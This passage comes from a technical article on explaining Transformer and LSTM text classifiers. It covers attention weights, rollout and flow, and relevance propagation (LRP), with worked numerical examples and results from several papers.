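In the small classifier above, for example, giving "great" a weight of 0.18 and "a" the remaining 0.82 also produces a score of 0.9. An average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens, so many more combinations of weights can produce the same score. Attention did matter in some cases. When a network diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes, apparently on the basis of a few decisive words, changing the weights often changed the answer.

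Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose the alternatives separately for each review and had not shown that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might offer *an* explanation without being the only one. Even if other weights would have given the same answer, the actual weights may still have played a part.

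Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered F1 from 0.831 to 0.822 on the treebank and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The difference was so small on two news datasets that they dropped those datasets from the later tests. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance, and on the treebank it varied surprisingly little.

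Wiegreffe and Pinter next succeeded in training complete networks to imitate the original model's predictions while using different attention. On IMDB, one of these networks matched the original's performance, with an F1 of 0.905, though its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.615. To test whether its weights were as informative as the original's, the researchers gave these weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context.

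| Source of the simpler network's attention weights | F1, treebank | F1, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler network most, so they contain information about which words matter for sentiment. The network did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights.

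Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention is not arbitrary, and that the hand-set weights had made it look easier to manipulate than it is. But weights that help a second network are not necessarily faithful to the first, and they also confirmed with their own adversary that a model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. They conclude that this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful account of a prediction. The sentiment data are also a weak test of either side's claims, since equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones.

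### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for the mixing of tokens in deeper layers. Their first method, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. Let $P^{(l)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, in which each row contains one token's weights for all tokens. Rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection, halves the sum so that each row still adds up to 1, and multiplies the layers together:

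$$A^{(l)}=0.5\,P^{(l)}+0.5\,I,\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(1)}=A^{(1)}$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the matrices as transition probabilities. On this reading, rollout gives the chance that a random walk from an output token down through the layers ends at a particular input token.

Take a network with two layers and two tokens, "not" and "great", in that order:

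$$P^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the residual connections and multiplying gives

$$A^{(2)}A^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.36&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the classifier predicts sentiment from the final vector of "great", which is the second row. The last layer's attention gives "not" a weight of 0.2, but rollout gives it 0.36. Of this, 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3) comes from information about "not" that entered the vector of "great" in the first layer and stayed there. The other 0.09 comes through the vector of "not" in the second layer.

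Attention flow, the second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest amount that could flow between the output token and each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "not", the two routes carry 0.1 and 0.3, so its flow is 0.4. For "great", they carry 0.1 and 0.7, so its flow is 0.8. The two flows add up to 1.2 because the method calculates each one separately. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by about 16, compared with 4 for rollout, and Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments because it is slow.

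Both methods assume that a layer mixes tokens linearly, in the proportions given by the attention weights. They give the residual connection half of the total weight, regardless of the size of the vector it carries. They leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. Their results are never negative and are the same for every class. Later versions weight the attention matrices by gradients and relevance to make the result specific to a class.

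Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer Transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, and on DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) trained on SST-2. The next table gives rank correlations for the last layer. Blank-out is the change in the predicted probability when an unknown-word token replaces a word.

| Task and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
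|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout clearly helped with verbs, where one noun usually determines the answer. For sentiment, all three correlations were close to zero. The sentiment result comes from only 100 sentences and a different model, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference. In generative models, which attend only to earlier tokens, both methods are also biased toward the start of the text unless the user corrects for it.

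### Adding the value vectors

In each head, the attention output is a sum of vectors $p_{ij}f(x_i)$, where $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_i)$ is the token's value after the head's output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length of its vector, $\lVert p_{ij}f(x_i)\rVert$, instead of by $p_{ij}$ alone.

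The correction makes a large difference in BERT. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, separators, full stops and commas received large attention weights but contributed little, because their transformed vectors were short. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, while its attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency. A heat map of raw weights would therefore highlight many tokens that add little to the result.

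A vector's length cannot be negative, so it does not show whether vectors reinforce or cancel each other. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) adds the alignment between each token's vector and the attention layer's output. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in the resulting contributions, or 45% when the first token was excluded. Multiplying the weights by alignment raised the 45% to 83%. In removal tests on four language models, raw attention was the worst indicator of which tokens mattered.

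The first token distorts these figures because it is often an attention sink, a token that attracts heavy attention despite carrying little meaning. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and similar models. But deleting it from the heat map would not be safe, because Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that shrinking its value vector made the model's predictions worse.

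Even with alignment, a negative sign means only that the token opposes the output of one layer. This may be unrelated to whether the token counts against a positive review.

### Recent tests on Transformer classifiers

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) tested attention rollout on a Transformer sentiment classifier. Rollout often emphasised the classification token, punctuation and common function words over words that express sentiment. People would find such an explanation less plausible, but the classifier might really have used those tokens.

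Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, measured plausibility on BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved training. The models detected biased sentences in the news, and experts had marked the words responsible. A score of 0.5 means a method ranks the marked words no better than chance. With standard training, the classification token's attention scored 0.47 to 0.55, rollout scored 0.43 to 0.52, and attention multiplied by its gradient scored 0.58 to 0.69. Training models to attend to the marked words raised the score of plain attention in both RoBERTa models but lowered it in both BERT models.

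The most direct evidence on faithfulness in sentiment classification comes from Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*. They masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how BERT's predictions changed on SST-2, IMDB and a news dataset. Methods based only on attention weights did notably worse than those that also used gradients, and worse than SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly hidden versions of a text. Eggen and colleagues suggest that most attention weights describe relations between tokens and have no direct connection to the output.

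Some researchers still defend attention. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal proofs against it are mistaken. They extract what they call efficient attention, the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, and report that it has a causal role in predictions on tasks that require context. They are defending a processed form of attention rather than the raw weights that a heat map usually shows. The results of Eggen and colleagues also suggest that attention can be a useful part of an explanation method. When they multiplied the classification token's attention weights by their positive gradients, the resulting word scores performed about as well as SHAP and needed only one forward and one backward pass.

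## Why does relevance propagation fail in a Transformer?

Relevance propagation has to go through every operation between the logit and the words. The Deep Taylor rules cover weighted sums and ReLUs, but a Transformer also multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the text, divides vectors by their standard deviation, and uses a softmax to turn attention scores into weights.

Ali and colleagues tested whether Gradient×Input conserves relevance in two Transformers, one trained on SST-2 and one on handwritten digits, by comparing the sum of the input scores with the output. The sums differed from the output in both models, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it. Ali and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads and layer normalisation, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) names the same two causes.

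Gradient×Input is a useful starting point because it matches the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=0$ in linear layers. Its behaviour in many other layers follows from a theorem of Euler's. If multiplying all of a layer's inputs by $t$ multiplies all of its outputs by $t^k$, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=k\sum_j R(y_j)$$

Conservation therefore holds only if $k=1$.

| Operation | Outputs when all inputs double | $k$ | Total relevance passed down |
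|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum without a bias, or rectifier | Double | 1 | Unchanged |
| Product of two inputs | Quadruple | 2 | Doubles |
| Normalisation without its small constant | Stay the same | 0 | Falls to zero |

### Products count relevance twice

In the attention sum $y=\sum_i p_iv_i$, both the weights $p_i$ and the values $v_i$ depend on the text. The epsilon rule is designed for products in which one factor is a fixed parameter. If we treat the weights as fixed, each value $v_i$ receives the share $p_iv_i/y$ of the relevance $R$, and these shares add up to $R$. If we treat the values as fixed, each weight $p_i$ receives that same share, so the total is again $R$. Applying the rule to both factors therefore passes on $2R$ instead of $R$.

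Chefer and colleagues proved that this happens in every matrix product. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) showed that the z-plus rule has the same flaw, and found one of the two flawed rules in each of two earlier adaptations of LRP to translation models. The dot product of queries and keys is also a product of two quantities that depend on the text, so it doubles the relevance that reaches it. Even one doubling per layer would multiply the total by 4,096 over BERT's twelve layers if all the relevance went through attention, but some of it bypasses attention through the residual connections.

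The simplest correction is to give each factor half the relevance, as AttnLRP does. This restores the sum, but the shares then depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $2\times3\times4=24$. If a network computes $(2\times3)\times4$, the rule assigns 12 to the product in brackets and 12 to the 4, then splits the first 12 equally, so the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes $2\times(3\times4)$ instead, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The two networks always produce the same output, and setting any input to zero reduces it from 24 to 0 in both.

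You et al. also tested this on small networks that classified handwritten digits using attention without a softmax. Without the softmax, $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal, so they built two networks with the same weights and outputs that differed only in the order of multiplication. The relevance scores from the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, where identical explanations would give 1. A standard Transformer can't be reordered this way because it applies the softmax between the two products. The result shows that relevance under the equal split depends on how a network performs a calculation as well as what it calculates, but the experiment doesn't measure how large this effect is in a sentiment classifier.

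### An attention head adds a covariance

Gradient×Input does not simply double the relevance in a complete attention head, because the softmax turns the matches into weights. Suppose a head has two tokens with one number each, and the value of "great" is 3 and the value of "dull" is −1. The query is fixed, and each token's match with it is 0.3466 times the token's value.

The matches are then 1.04 and −0.35. They differ by 1.386, and $e^{1.386}=4$, so "great" gets four times the weight of "dull". The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is $0.8\times3+0.2\times(-1)=2.2$.

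A change in a token's value $x_i$ affects the output directly and also changes the token's match, and so its weight. The derivative includes both effects:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}=p_i+0.3466\,p_i\,(x_i-y)$$

For "great", this is $0.8+0.22=1.02$. For "dull", it is $0.2-0.22=-0.02$. Multiplying each derivative by the token's value gives the Gradient×Input scores.

| | great | dull | Sum |
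|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | −1 | |
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weight × value | 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Gradient×Input | 3.07 | 0.02 | 3.09 |

The relevance scores add up to 0.89 more than the output, and "dull" now appears to support the positive output. Its derivative is negative because a higher value for "dull" would also draw attention away from "great", and this loss slightly outweighs the direct gain. Multiplying the derivative by the value of −1 makes the score positive. But two tests indicate that "dull" lowers the output. Deleting it would leave all the attention on "great" and raise the output from 2.2 to 3, while setting its value to zero would raise the output only to 2.22.

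The excess of 0.89 is the covariance between the tokens' matches and their values, with the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues derived the general equation. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that supply keys and values, $x'_j$ the tokens that supply queries, $m_{ij}$ the match between them and $y_j$ the head's output for token $j$. Then

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+\sum_j R(x'_j)=\sum_j R(y_j)+2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(m_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

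One covariance comes through the keys and the other through the queries. The two-token example has only one because its query is fixed. If the token behind the query also received relevance, it would get another 0.89, for a total of 3.97. Ali and colleagues state the equation for matches and tokens with a mean of zero, but both terms in their longer version are already covariances, so the result holds without that assumption.

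Relevance would be conserved if matches and values were unrelated, but they probably are related, because a Transformer computes both from the same token vectors. The sign of the extra term varies between heads. A head that attends most to tokens that raise the score receives too much relevance, and one that attends most to tokens that lower it receives too little. Ali and colleagues remove the term by treating the attention weights as constants.

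### Normalisation removes almost all the relevance

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean is a linear step and conserves relevance. Dividing by the standard deviation does not, because doubling the vector also doubles its standard deviation and leaves the output unchanged. Ali and colleagues proved that Gradient×Input passes on only

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)=\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

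Here $\epsilon$ is the constant in the normalisation formula, not the one in the epsilon rule. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the fraction of relevance that remains is 1/1,000,001, or about one millionth. A total relevance of 5 above the layer becomes 0.000005 below it. The loss is 99.9999%, not the 99% that Achtibat and colleagues give for these values.

The individual scores do not shrink in the same way. For example, the vector (1, 1, −2) has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so its first normalised value is 0.71 if we ignore $\epsilon$. To explain this value, Gradient×Input assigns 0.35 to the first input, −0.35 to the second and 0 to the third. These scores still rank the inputs, but they add up to 0 rather than 0.71.

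In BERT, normalisation follows each residual connection, so no relevance can bypass it. Each normalisation erases the total relevance arriving from above, and the attention layer below then adds its own covariance, which the next normalisation erases. The sum at the input therefore depends mainly on the first layer's attention and bears little relation to the logit. LLaMA models use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. It has the same defect, since doubling the vector leaves its output unchanged too.

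A user may not notice this failure. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that if even one normalisation layer in an image-classifying Transformer ran without its special rule, the relevance in the deeper layers summed to exactly zero, and the software reported no error. A layer can miss its rule because a widely used model library defines its own versions of the normalisation layer, and a correction made to the standard version may not apply to them. The heat maps still located objects well, since a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. Their program now stops whenever a normalisation layer runs without its rule. In a text classifier, a test that only checks the ranking of words would miss the same error.

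Faulty propagation can also distort how tokens are ranked by relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on sentences in which a language model had correctly predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. The verb's subject should be among the most relevant tokens for this prediction. In the next table, a method succeeds if the subject is among its two highest-scoring tokens.

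| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8% | 28% |
| Gradient×Input | 29% | 26% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% |

On GPT-2, an earlier generative Transformer from OpenAI, Gradient×Input did no better than chance, even though the gradient itself clearly contained information about the subject. One likely reason is that positive and negative terms cancel when Gradient×Input adds up a token's coordinates, while the size of a gradient is a sum of terms that cannot be negative. These results concern grammar, and Gradient×Input may do better on reviews, where several words often point to the same answer.

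### Softmax produces weights from nothing

When all inputs are zero, a linear layer without a bias outputs zero, but a softmax with $N$ inputs outputs $1/N$ for each. Achtibat and colleagues compare this constant $1/N$ to a bias, since no input is responsible for it.

The constant part can be large, as it is in the two-token head. A first-order Taylor expansion at the actual matches splits the weight of 0.80 on "great" into 0.22 from the matches and 0.58 from the bias. For "dull", the weight of 0.20 splits into −0.22 from the matches and 0.42 from the bias. Because attention weights always sum to 1, the two bias parts add up to 1 and the contributions of the matches cancel.

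Strict conservation would require assigning the bias's relevance to the matches. Earlier methods either spread this relevance evenly over the inputs or passed each weight's relevance unchanged to the corresponding match. Both can assign relevance to a match of zero, and the next step then divides by zero. Suppose a match is zero because its two contributions are 2 and −2, and it receives a relevance of 0.5. With a stabilising constant of $10^{-6}$, the epsilon rule assigns 1,000,000 to one contribution and −1,000,000 to the other.

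Achtibat and colleagues observed this on LLaMa 2-7b. They gave it a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922, and computed relevance scores for one digit of its correct answer. When the bias's relevance stayed with the bias, or when no relevance entered the softmax, the scores lay between −4 and 4. With either of the two strict approaches, they ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$, and the heat map looked like random noise.

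Another option is to drop the bias and divide the relevance in proportion to the matches' contributions alone. This avoids assigning relevance to a zero match, but it can reverse signs. In the example, the weight on "dull" is 0.2 while its matches contribute −0.22, so dividing by −0.22 instead of 0.2 changes the sign of every share.

AttnLRP therefore does not redistribute the bias's relevance to the inputs. Nishankar and colleagues found that under this rule only 29% of the relevance reached the image in their classifiers, compared with 82% when they treated the attention weights as fixed. They consider the map this rule produces a heuristic that no longer decomposes the logit, although it located objects better on one model. Achtibat and colleagues do not count the missing relevance as lost, because Bach and colleagues had already treated a bias as an extra neuron with its own share of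 relevance. They and Nishankar's group disagree about what conservation means, but on either view 71% of the score in that experiment did not reach the image, so the input scores alone do not account for the prediction.

You et al. point out two further problems with passing relevance through a softmax. If all the matches are equal, the weights are equal too, and LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that may have contributed nothing. The second problem is that a first-order expansion describes the softmax poorly when the matches are large but similar. With two matches of 10, for example, each weight is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to its own match is 0.25. Under the expansion, lowering one match to zero would change its weight to $0.5-0.25\times10=-2$, which is impossible. The weight would actually fall to 0.00005.

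### Residual connections can cancel

The addition in a residual connection conserves relevance, but the shares can become enormous if the two terms nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues give the example

$$u=e^a,\qquad v=1-e^a,\qquad u+v=1$$

If the sum has a relevance of 1, the standard rule assigns $e^a$ to $u$ and $1-e^a$ to $v$. With $a=10$, these shares are about 22,026 and −22,025. They add up to 1, so they would pass a conservation check.

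The epsilon rule has the same weakness in ordinary linear layers, as the earlier example with contributions of 5 and −4.9 showed, but the weakness can appear more often in a Transformer. BERT has two residual connections in each of its twelve layers, and each adds 768 pairs of numbers for every token. Chefer and colleagues limit this problem by rescaling the totals of the two branches.

How a program computes relevance also matters. Arras and colleagues note that Gradient×Input multiplies activations by derivatives and never divides by a sum, so it needs no stabilising constant. A residual connection then passes the same derivative to both branches, and a branch's share of the relevance becomes very large only if its activation or the derivative is large. This prevents explosions like the one in LLaMa 2-7b, where relevance had reached a quantity equal to zero. It does not help when the two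 branches contain large, opposing numbers, as in Chefer and colleagues' example, where Gradient×Input gives exactly the same shares as the standard rule.

### Negative activations

The z-plus rule requires inputs that are zero or positive, but the GELU function in BERT's feed-forward blocks can output negative numbers. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input, so it turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16.

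With GELU, whose outputs can be negative, the z-plus rule no longer guarantees positive scores and becomes as unstable as the epsilon rule. Suppose GELU outputs of −0.16 and 0.20 enter a neuron with weights of 1, and the neuron has a relevance of 1. The rule divides each contribution by their sum, 0.04, and assigns scores of −4 and 5. It also ignores negative weights, so it leaves out a negative activation with a negative weight even though their product is positive. Chefer and colleagues instead keep the activation-weight pairs whose product is not negative.

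Replacing GELU with a rectifier would solve only part of the problem. Normalised vectors also contain negative numbers, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, and these vectors are the inputs to the query, key and value matrices and to the first layer of each feed-forward block. The original z-plus rule is therefore unsuitable for much of a Transformer, while the epsilon rule accepts inputs of either sign.

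GELU causes a separate problem for Gradient×Input. A rectifier passes relevance through unchanged because doubling its input doubles its output. GELU curves near zero, so its slope does not match the ratio of output to input. When the input is 1, a relevance of 1 at GELU's output becomes 1.29 at its input. When the input is −1, it becomes −0.53, which also reverses the sign.

GELU is the easiest obstacle to remove because it has one input and one output, so the input can take all the relevance. Arras and colleagues note that this is safe because GELU outputs zero for an input of zero. A zero input therefore has no relevance to receive, unlike a zero match score in a softmax, which still produces a positive output.

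### Words and their positions

Relevance can also be lost after it has passed through all the layers. BERT's input vectors combine token and position embeddings, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that a method violates conservation if it ignores the position embeddings' share of the relevance.

Ali and colleagues avoid this loss by treating the combined vector as the input, so the score for "great" includes the relevance of its position in the sentence. In a review such as "not a great film", where word order affects the meaning, a high score for "great" could partly reflect that it comes third. Separate scores for words and positions would show this, but someone reading a heat map would still have to decide whether the position's share belongs to the word.

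## How did early methods combine Deep Taylor relevance with attention?

Several early attempts to pass relevance through attention concerned machine translation, where a user may want to know which source words led to a given translated word. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a recurrent network with attention, trained on 1.25 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences. Their method divided the value of any internal vector among the source words and the English words already produced. They used the basic LRP rule for weighted sums. Where the network multiplied two quantities, they divided the relevance in proportion to the two values, so factors of 0.9 and 2 received 31% and 69%. In the later LSTM tests on film reviews, this proportional split did only slightly better than random deletion.

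Ding and colleagues used their scores to study translation errors. One Chinese sentence meant that without a solution to the problem of subsistence there could be no talk of development. The network dropped the negation and wrote "we will talk about development". When it produced "about", the most relevant source word was the Chinese word for "not", according to both the attention weights and LRP. Ding and colleagues suggest that the words "will talk", already in the translation, determined what came next. A high score for "not" therefore doesn't prove that a network has reversed the meaning of the words around it. Their evidence consists of selected examples like this one, and they didn't measure how accurate the scores are.

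In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) applied the same rules to Transformers that translated English into Russian, German or French. Each model's encoder, which processes the source sentence, had six layers of eight attention heads. To rank these 48 heads rather than the words, they stopped the propagation before it reached the input. They summed the relevance of each head's outputs and averaged it over many sentences. In every layer, a few heads were much more relevant than the rest. Some of the top heads attended to a neighbouring word, others to a grammatically related word such as a verb's subject, and one in the first layer attended to rare words.

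To check the ranking, Voita and colleagues trained English–Russian models to switch heads off. On one dataset, a model with 10 of its 48 heads left stayed within 0.15 points of the original BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations. The models kept heads with recognisable roles the longest. This supports the ranking only indirectly, because the models kept learning during pruning and some roles moved to other heads.

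### A Taylor expansion at zero

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, carried relevance all the way to the words. For the softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections, they used a first-order Taylor expansion with the zero vector as the reference point. If an operation $f$ has $n$ inputs, input $i$ contributes

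$$z_i=\frac{f(0)}{n}+x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

with the derivative taken at the actual input. The method then discards negative contributions and divides the relevance in proportion to the positive ones.

The softmax outputs $1/n$ when all $n$ inputs are zero, so zero is not a root point, and the formula spreads this constant evenly over the inputs. In the two-token head, "great" had an attention weight of 0.80, and the scaled matches were 1.04 for "great" and −0.35 for "dull". The constant is 0.5, which gives each match 0.25. The derivative terms add 0.17 for "great" and 0.06 for "dull", so the contributions are 0.42 and 0.31. The match of "dull" receives 42% of the relevance of the weight on "great", mostly because of the constant.

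In layer normalisation, discarding negative contributions prevents the total from cancelling to zero. For the vector (1, 1, −2), the terms for the first normalised value were 0.35, −0.35 and 0, which add up to zero. If only positive terms count, the first input receives all the relevance. This restores conservation but leaves out the second input's equally large opposing effect.

The researchers inspected heat maps and chose this setting because including negative contributions did not produce patterns they considered reasonable, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They also treated the rest of the attention calculation as linear, although the product of attention weights and values is linear only if one of the two is held fixed.

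Voita and colleagues were interested in groups of words. Since the relevances have a fixed total, they could compare the share of the whole source sentence with the share of the translation so far. In English–French translation, averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. It dropped sharply when they replaced the translation so far with the beginning of an unrelated sentence, even if the replacement was only one token long. This fits earlier observations that translation models sometimes produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Such averages can show how a model behaves in general, but they don't test whether the score of any single word is right.

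### Weighting attention by relevance and gradients

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues introduced a method for scoring words in classifiers. It passes relevance back through the network with modified Deep Taylor rules, multiplies the relevance of the attention weights in every layer by gradients, and traces the result to the input in the same way as attention rollout. The heat map shows these traced scores rather than the relevance that reaches the words in the backward pass.

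Propagation starts with a relevance of 1 for the class to explain and 0 for every other class, whatever the logits are. Each layer then follows a generic rule:

$$R_j=\sum_i x_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

Here $x_j$ is an input to the layer, $L_i$ is one of its outputs, and $R_i$ is the relevance of that output. For a weighted sum without a bias, this is the basic LRP rule. For layers with learned weights, the method leaves out negative contributions. In the additive classifier for "not a great film", leaving them out would give 95% of the relevance to "great", 5% to "film" and none to "not".

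For matrix products and residual connections, the method rescales the relevance. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the totals that the generic rule assigns to the two quantities $u$ and $v$ that the operation combines, and let $R$ be the total that arrives from above. The rescaled relevance of each element of $u$ is

$$\bar R^{u}_j=R^{u}_j\;\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\;\frac{R}{S_u}$$

and the formula for $v$ is the same with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. The two new totals always add up to $R$. In a matrix product, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $R$, so the rescaling leaves each factor with half, as in AttnLRP.

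In a residual connection, the rescaling keeps both totals between 0 and $R$. The two branches that had relevances of about 22,026 and −22,025 end up with about 0.5 each. This prevents the explosion but can reverse signs. Suppose two branches contribute 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and the sum has a relevance of 1. The generic rule gives them 1.5 and −0.5, and the rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25, so the branch that lowered the sum now appears to support it.

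Every attention head now has a matrix of relevances $R^A$, one for each attention weight, and a matrix of gradients $\nabla A$, which measure how the output for the chosen class responds to each weight. The method multiplies the two matrices element by element, sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection:

$$\bar A=I+\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A\odot R^{A})^{+}\right]$$

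Here, $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication, the superscript $+$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads. Chefer and colleagues use gradients and relevance because a simple average would give too much weight to heads that hardly affect the prediction.

Here is how this works for the classification token in a layer with two heads:

| | not | great |
|---|---|---|
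| Head 1: relevance × gradient | 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Head 2: relevance × gradient | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 |
| Average of all values | 0 | 0.55 |
| Average with negatives set to zero | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two heads cancel for "not", but the method gives it 0.1 because it removes negative values before averaging.

The last step multiplies the matrices of all layers, from the last layer down to the first, and takes the row that belongs to the classification token. Suppose the layer in the table is the upper of two, and the tokens are the classification token, "not" and "great", in that order. With an invented matrix for the lower layer, the calculation is

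$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.2\\0&1&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The method drops the entry for the classification token, leaving scores of 0.4 for "not" and 0.8 for "great". Of the 0.4 for "not", 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) comes through "great", because the lower layer mixed information about "not" into the vector for "great".

### The test on film reviews

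Chefer and colleagues tested the method on text with the Movie Reviews set from ERASER, which has 1,600 reviews for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They trained BERT-base to classify the reviews as positive or negative, then generated an explanation for the correct class of each test review. The model accepted at most 512 tokens, so they probably had to shorten many reviews.

For each method, they highlighted the 10 highest-scoring tokens, then 20, and so on up to 80, and compared them with the tokens that people had marked. They measured the match with token-F1, which combines the share of highlighted tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method had highlighted. The new method scored highest at every cutoff, ahead of rollout, raw attention, ordinary LRP, Grad-CAM and what they call partial LRP. Grad-CAM is an image-explanation method that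 weights internal activations by gradients. Partial LRP adapts the 2019 work on translation heads and displays the relevance of the last layer's attention weights.

Agreement with human markings measures plausibility, and this comparison rewards methods for highlighting evidence for both classes, which an explanation of one class should avoid. The annotators marked whole sentences, which often contain both positive and negative words. Chefer and colleagues note that partial LRP highlighted both kinds of words, whichever class it was explaining, and that this helped its score. A method that highlighted only the evidence for one class would match fewer of the marked tokens.

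In their heat maps, the new method highlighted different words when explaining the positive and negative classes for the same review, whereas partial LRP's highlights hardly changed. Rollout mostly highlighted the separator token. BERT's vocabulary splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported opposite classes, so a user who wants a single score for the word has to decide how to combine them.

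### Which component mattered?

The other experiments, including those that compared versions of the method, used images. The classifier was ViT, a Transformer that treats square patches of an image as tokens. For the first two columns of the next table, Chefer and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Accuracy should fall quickly if the most relevant pixels are removed first, and slowly if the least relevant are removed first. The third column shows the percentage of pixels that the heat map correctly assigned to the object or the background.

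| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Object located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.0 | 54.2 | 79.7 |
| Attention weights instead of gradients | 18.2 | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| Last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 78.3 |
| One layer near the input only | 27.3 | 37.4 | 60.3 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Partial LRP | 19.6 | 50.5 | 76.3 |
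| Ordinary LRP down to the pixels | 41.9 | 43.5 | 51.1 |

Removing the gradients worsened each measure by about one to two points, and so did using only the last layer. The last-layer version still did better than partial LRP, which uses the same layer. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients, and less from tracing the result through the layers.

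Gradients probably also make the heat map specific to a class. Explaining the true class instead of the predicted one improved the full method's first score from 17.0 to 16.0. The scores for ordinary and partial LRP barely changed, although both methods start from the chosen class.

Ordinary LRP's poor result is weak evidence against Deep Taylor relevance itself, because that baseline used the original rules, without the changes for negative activations, products and residual connections. The table also doesn't show whether the new method needs relevance at all, since all three reduced versions kept it.

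### The version without relevance

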